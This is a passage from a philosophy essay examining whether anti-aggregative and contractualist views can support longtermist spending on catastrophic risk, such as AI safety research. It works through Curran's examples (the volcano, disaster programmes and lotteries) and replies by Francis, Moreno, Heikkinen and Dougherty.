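A partially aggregative view can also support the research in another way. Curran discounts each complaint first and then asks whether it is relevant. If we reverse the order, the 100 million complaints are clearly relevant to the patients' complaints, because they are complaints against death. We can then add them up and discount the total, which gives the equivalent of 50 deaths against ten.

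Curran replies with the example of the flight path over a small island, this time with a single inhabitant. Discounting was meant to let us open the route. But if we judged relevance before discounting, we would compare the passengers' convenience with the islander's full complaint against death, find the convenience irrelevant, and have to keep the route closed.

This reply works against someone who applies the reversed order to every complaint. Francis's own theory avoids it by separating two kinds of strength that we usually conflate. One is a claim's power to remain relevant when a stronger claim competes with it, and the other is its power to make weaker claims irrelevant. Francis measures the first by the worst harm the person might suffer, without discounting that harm for its improbability, and the second by the person's expected loss. The islander's claim then remains relevant but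 is too weak to exclude the passengers' convenience, so we may open the route. The claims of the 100 million also remain relevant, and their expected losses add up to enough that Arthur should fund the research.

Curran's flight path example therefore doesn't show that partially aggregative views must discount first. But Francis's alternative has an implication that is hard to accept. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will be killed unless we step in, and we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian's risk of death is tiny, so on this view the migraines count, and if there are enough of them we should prevent them and let the Californian die. Francis accepts this, and defends it by estimating that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, though it is far from obvious that we should stop making these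 systems.

A worse problem may be that very few claims will ever be irrelevant if a claim remains relevant whenever the person *might* die. A delayed train passenger might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying because of the delay. On Francis's definitions, this makes the passenger's claim relevant to the claim of the man on the track, and we would then count the passenger's whole expected loss, including the inconvenience. With enough passengers, we would have to let the train run him over. To avoid this, Francis would have to count only the part of each passenger's loss that comes from the risk of death, or ignore risks below some threshold. If the threshold were higher than five in ten million, Arthur would again treat the patients.

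## Replies, costs and the long-term work that survives

Curran's argument seems to prove too much. Governments pay for protection against floods, earthquakes and eruptions that will probably not happen in any given year, when they could spend the money on patients who are certain to die without it. In Curran's Natural Disaster case, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could instead pay to treat Donald, who lives far away and has a fatal illness.

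The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But the risk is dependent, so on a fully non-aggregative view Donald's complaint is stronger than that of any resident. This is hard to accept, because most people think a government may protect the city, and many would say it must. Curran agrees, and offers anti-aggregationists two ways to avoid this conclusion, both of which use the ex post measure.

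### Judging whole programmes

We could assess a government's disaster measures together instead of one at a time. In Curran's Lottery, we can either save one person or take one of N tickets, and if ours wins, 100,000 people who would otherwise have died will live. With 2,000 tickets, ours is worth 50 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly lose, so an ex post anti-aggregationist saves the one person. In Grand Lottery, we can either save X people or take one ticket in each of X such lotteries. If X is large enough, we can be confident of winning at least once, so an ex post anti-aggregationist hardly discounts the complaints of the people we would save. Curran thinks a national programme of disaster protection is like Grand Lottery, because some of the disasters will happen sooner or later, and some of the measures will save people when they do.

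The size of the programme required depends on how likely each measure is to save anyone. If each of *n* independent measures has a chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 0.05% chance in the volcano case, 2,000 measures give only a 63% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 6,000 to reach 95%. A large country could perhaps carry out that many over several decades. In Catastrophic Risk, where Arthur's donation has a five-in-ten-million chance of making the difference, reaching 95% takes about six million measures. Curran concludes that nobody could run a programme of catastrophic risk reduction on the scale required.

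The obstacle is even greater than this suggests, because Arthur can't overcome it by repeating his donation. The catastrophe in his case has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so even a programme that removed the risk altogether would have only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. He would need millions of separate catastrophes to guard against. Likewise, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, no amount of spending can have more than a 0.1% chance of preventing one.

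Curran admits that the programme answer has problems. Suppose a programme has a 70% chance of saving lives. A complaint against death discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's, so a fully non-aggregative view rules the programme out, which seems absurd. A contractualist could accept this and point out that the view at least doesn't rule out the most reliable programmes. Or they could adopt a partially aggregative view, on which complaints at 70% of full strength are presumably relevant to Donald's and we may add them up.

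A worse problem is that a programme can pass even if it includes useless measures. Suppose we add a measure that achieves nothing to a programme that will almost certainly save thousands of people. The enlarged programme still passes, as long as the addition doesn't spoil the programme's prospects or leave unmet as many equally strong complaints as the programme satisfies. Arthur's AI research seems to meet these conditions. If we add it to a flood defence programme that will save thousands, the enlarged programme is still almost certain to save far more people than the ten patients we leave untreated. So without some rule about what may go into a programme, the answer that permits the volcano project also permits the work that Curran meant to rule out.

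### Unlikely disasters and unreliable measures

Curran's other answer applies to single measures and depends on why they are unlikely to succeed. Engineers know how to design buildings that stay up in an earthquake, and an evacuation plan reliably saves lives if a volcano erupts. These measures will probably save nobody this year, but only because the disaster probably won't happen. Curran argues that the main difficulty with the far future is that we don't know how to influence it. Even if a catastrophe is very likely, our attempt to prevent it may make almost no difference.

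A reliable measure becomes more likely to save someone the longer it lasts. Curran doesn't say whether the volcano's 0.05% risk is annual, but if it is, a permanent fix would have about a 39% chance of saving a city within a thousand years and about a 95% chance within six thousand. The chance doesn't grow in the same way if we doubt that the measure works at all. Curran accepts the "peculiar result" that this growing chance lets contractualists support some very long-term projects, at least if they measure complaints ex post.

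The distinction is useful, but it separates measures we have reason to trust from measures we don't, rather than natural disasters from the catastrophes that longtermists worry about. An asteroid deflection system that we knew to work and could maintain would be like the volcano project, even though an asteroid could kill everyone. Speculative research on AI safety would belong with the measures we don't have reason to trust, but only for as long as it remained speculative.

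### How much can we reduce the risk?

Catastrophic Risk starts from a one-in-a-million danger, and longtermists may object that the dangers they care about are much more likely. Curran replies that this makes little difference, because our control over the far future is poor whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is tiny to begin with, even removing it changes little. Curran considers this an advantage of the ex post view, because it protects us from Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands our money and promises in return to avert an extremely improbable but enormous disaster.

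Curran allows that a high initial risk might matter in one way, because people in grave danger are badly off in expectation and many theories give extra weight to helping the worse off. This is unlikely to change the result in Arthur's case, since his ten patients face near-certain death and nobody in the future can be at much greater risk of dying. It could matter if some future people face a fate much worse than death.

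The reply about our limited influence is convincing for a single donor, but less so for a government. Suppose a large national programme would cut everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. Curran does not apply the Sacrifice Test to a reduction of this size, but we can. At the rate Francis cites, that equals the risk from 100,000 car journeys, or ten a day for 27 years. We would admire Harry for crossing the road at a 1% risk of death, but it is hard to say that not crossing would be wrong.

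If he may stay, the test gives us no reason to ignore the complaints of 100 million people, which together amount to a million deaths. The volcano's 0.05% risk, equal to that of 5,000 car journeys, might also pass the test, and a partially aggregative view might then let us protect the city without appealing to programmes. On a fully non-aggregative view, the patients would still take priority, because each has a complaint about a hundred times as strong as that of anyone the programme protects.

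So a partially aggregative view may favour a programme against catastrophe if it is large and effective enough, even if the view also implies that Arthur should not contribute to it instead of helping a patient. The boundary must lie somewhere between five in ten million and one in a hundred, but nobody has said where. It also matters whether we assess the donation or the programme it belongs to, the same difficulty that useless measures raised above.

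### Should governments reason differently?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the benefits to people alive today. Their case rests on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up benefits across people. If each of 100 million people would pay $5 for a small cut in their own risk of death, the total benefit is $500 million, which can easily exceed the value the analysis puts on ten patients' lives. Curran's objection applies to this reasoning as much as to longtermism, and the people at risk in Arthur's country are alive today.

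Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, describes a way to reach some of the same policies without adding up harms across people. Suppose people choose an emergency policy before they know where disaster will strike. Each is more likely to end up in a large group of victims than in a small one, so each has a selfish reason to prefer saving the larger group. The policy is better for every person separately, and nobody has to claim that five deaths are worse than one. But Moreno insists that the ignorance must be real and denies that the argument extends to the far future. People alive today know that they would lose out under a policy that counted all future generations equally, and it is hard to make sense of an agreement with people who haven't been born.

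Moreno's argument would support protecting the city from the volcano if the residents and Donald had settled the policy before he fell ill. It might even support Arthur's AI research, which saves 50 lives in expectation, over helping the patients, which saves ten, if everyone once had the same chance of being in either group. This gives anti-aggregationists a reason to fund the protection of people now living from catastrophes, but not a reason to accept longtermism.

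Heikkinen has since offered longtermists a reply that also relies on the special position of governments. *Evaluating strong longtermism* (Heikkinen 2022), a master's-level thesis that includes a version of the anti-aggregative challenge, suggests treating strong longtermism as a "public philosophy" that correctly describes what states ought to do but does not guide individual morality. Private citizens could then give priority to the people in front of them, while society as a whole would have to do far more than it now does to protect the long-term future. Heikkinen's later doctoral project, *Strong Longtermism as a Public Philosophy*, argues that governments must maximise the expected value of the long-term future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, likewise argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

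This suggestion is attractive because governments, unlike donors, can run thousands of measures, maintain them for generations and reduce some risks noticeably. But these advantages justify only the programmes that have them. They don't show that a state may add up claims in general. It isn't obvious, for example, why a state-owned railway should be freer than a bystander to let a train run over a man on the track. In a note on the thesis, Heikkinen calls the suggestion very tentative and says it still faces some big objections.

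### The case for adding up after all

Longtermists can also follow Heikkinen's original advice and argue that anti-aggregative views are false. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two claims most of us would accept are inconsistent. The first is that if we can either save one person or relieve the headaches of a great many others, we must save the one. The second is that it is not wrong to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. Dougherty's reason is that if we keep taking the tiny risk, someone is likely to die.

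Suppose a pill cures headaches but kills one in every ten million people who take it. A doctor may surely give it to a patient who wants it. If so, she may give it to the next patient, and the one after that, until 100 million people have taken it. By then we should expect about ten deaths, and the chance that nobody has died is about one in 22,000. Yet if she had been offered 100 million headache cures at the start in exchange for ten deaths, an anti-aggregationist would have told her to refuse. So either it was wrong to give one of the pills, though it was just like all the others, or enough headaches can outweigh a death.

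One answer is that nobody in this story dies to relieve someone else's headache. Each patient ran a small risk for their own benefit, and the risk was worth taking for each of them. An anti-aggregationist who measures complaints ex ante can therefore allow the pills and still pull the lever in Late Train. But we can change the example so that the risk falls on other people. Suppose each time someone has a headache, a friend drives out to buy aspirin, with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. After 100 million trips, about ten pedestrians have died so that other people's headaches could be relieved. It seems just as hard to forbid any one of these trips.

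Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses an argument about risk to conclude that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, offers the most promising defence of these views, showing that similar arguments work even without risk. Wu infers that the real conflict is between partial aggregation and certain principles about choices made over time, and that we should reject those principles. These principles also clash with common beliefs unrelated to aggregation, such as that we needn't make very large sacrifices for strangers.

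Suppose you can stay at home, lose both arms saving one stranger, or lose both arms saving that stranger and another. You may stay at home instead of saving the two, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. You may also save the one instead of staying at home, which would be heroic. But you may not save the one instead of the two, since saving the second stranger would require no further sacrifice. Two permissible exchanges therefore add up to an impermissible one. Likewise, perhaps every aspirin trip is permissible although making all 100 million is not.

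This defence removes the contradiction but gives the drivers little guidance on when to stop, because on this view each trip is permissible but the whole series isn't. Curran's programme answer similarly justifies a set of disaster measures without justifying each measure. Curran notes that critics usually treat this feature as a defect of ex post views, but uses it to justify protecting the city from the volcano.

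Curran accepts that some readers will see longtermism's conflict with anti-aggregative views as another reason to reject those views, and doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. Curran finds it plausible both that we must save the man on the track and that we may at least attend to catastrophic risks, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow for both.

### Long-term work that anti-aggregationists can support

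If we keep the limits on aggregation, we should look for projects that are likely to succeed and would give future people large benefits. Curran's example is leaving money in trust, which might affect the future with high probability. What the money buys also matters. Lisa's foundation for minor ailments is a kind of trust, but a single lifesaving treatment takes priority over it. A trust that paid for lifesaving treatments would do better, since the people it saved would have as much at stake as anyone alive now.

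Even this works more clearly on the ex post measure. A trust may be certain to save ten people in the year 2300, but we don't know who they will be, and any particular person alive then has only a tiny chance of being among them. Their ex ante complaints are therefore as weak as those of Arthur's 100 million. The trust could avoid this problem by paying something to everybody, but each person would then receive very little.

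Faster progress has a similar drawback. If human life keeps getting better, and we can bring the improvements forward by funding research, health care and literacy, people at each later date will be better off than they would have been. Curran thinks we might be reasonably confident of achieving this, but doubts that it would do much for any one person. If well-being rises by 0.1% a year and we move progress forward by five years, each later life is about 0.5% better, roughly what five extra months would add to a life of eighty years. The total benefit could be enormous, but each person's complaint is weak compared with a complaint against death. If progress eventually levels off, people born after that point gain nothing from our having sped it up.

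Heikkinen suggests that longtermists who accept some limits on aggregation might concentrate on suffering risks, the danger of futures that contain terrible suffering. The people in such a future would have complaints at least as strong as any we could address today. Moreno gives anti-aggregationists a further reason to focus on suffering, which is that they can't let a large number of happier lives make up for one person's misery. But Heikkinen worries that even if we were sure to make the future less terrible, we might only be giving each of a vast number of possible people a tiny chance of benefiting. Curran adds that these risks are usually dependent, so they are also a problem ex post.

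Moreno reaches a more encouraging conclusion about where to direct our efforts, starting from an unusually strict view. Following the philosopher John Taurek, Moreno denies that numbers count, even when the harms are equal. On this view, if one person needs a whole supply of medicine to survive and five others need only a fifth of it each, we should toss a coin. We should still give priority to whoever has the strongest claim, either because we can help them most or because they are worst off. Since nearly everyone who will ever live may live in the far future, the person with the strongest claim is very probably there too. So the view at first seems to support focusing on the far future without adding up claims.

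That changes once we consider our chances of success. Like Curran, Moreno treats extinction as a dependent risk. Slightly reducing that risk is like making a ship slightly less likely to sink. We will probably save nobody, however many passengers are on board.

Moreno therefore expects the strongest claims to be in the near and medium term. More people will probably live in the next few centuries than are alive now, so some of them are likely to have very strong claims, and we may still have a fair chance of helping them. Helping them could include work to prevent extinction, if we can find ways to reduce the risk enough.
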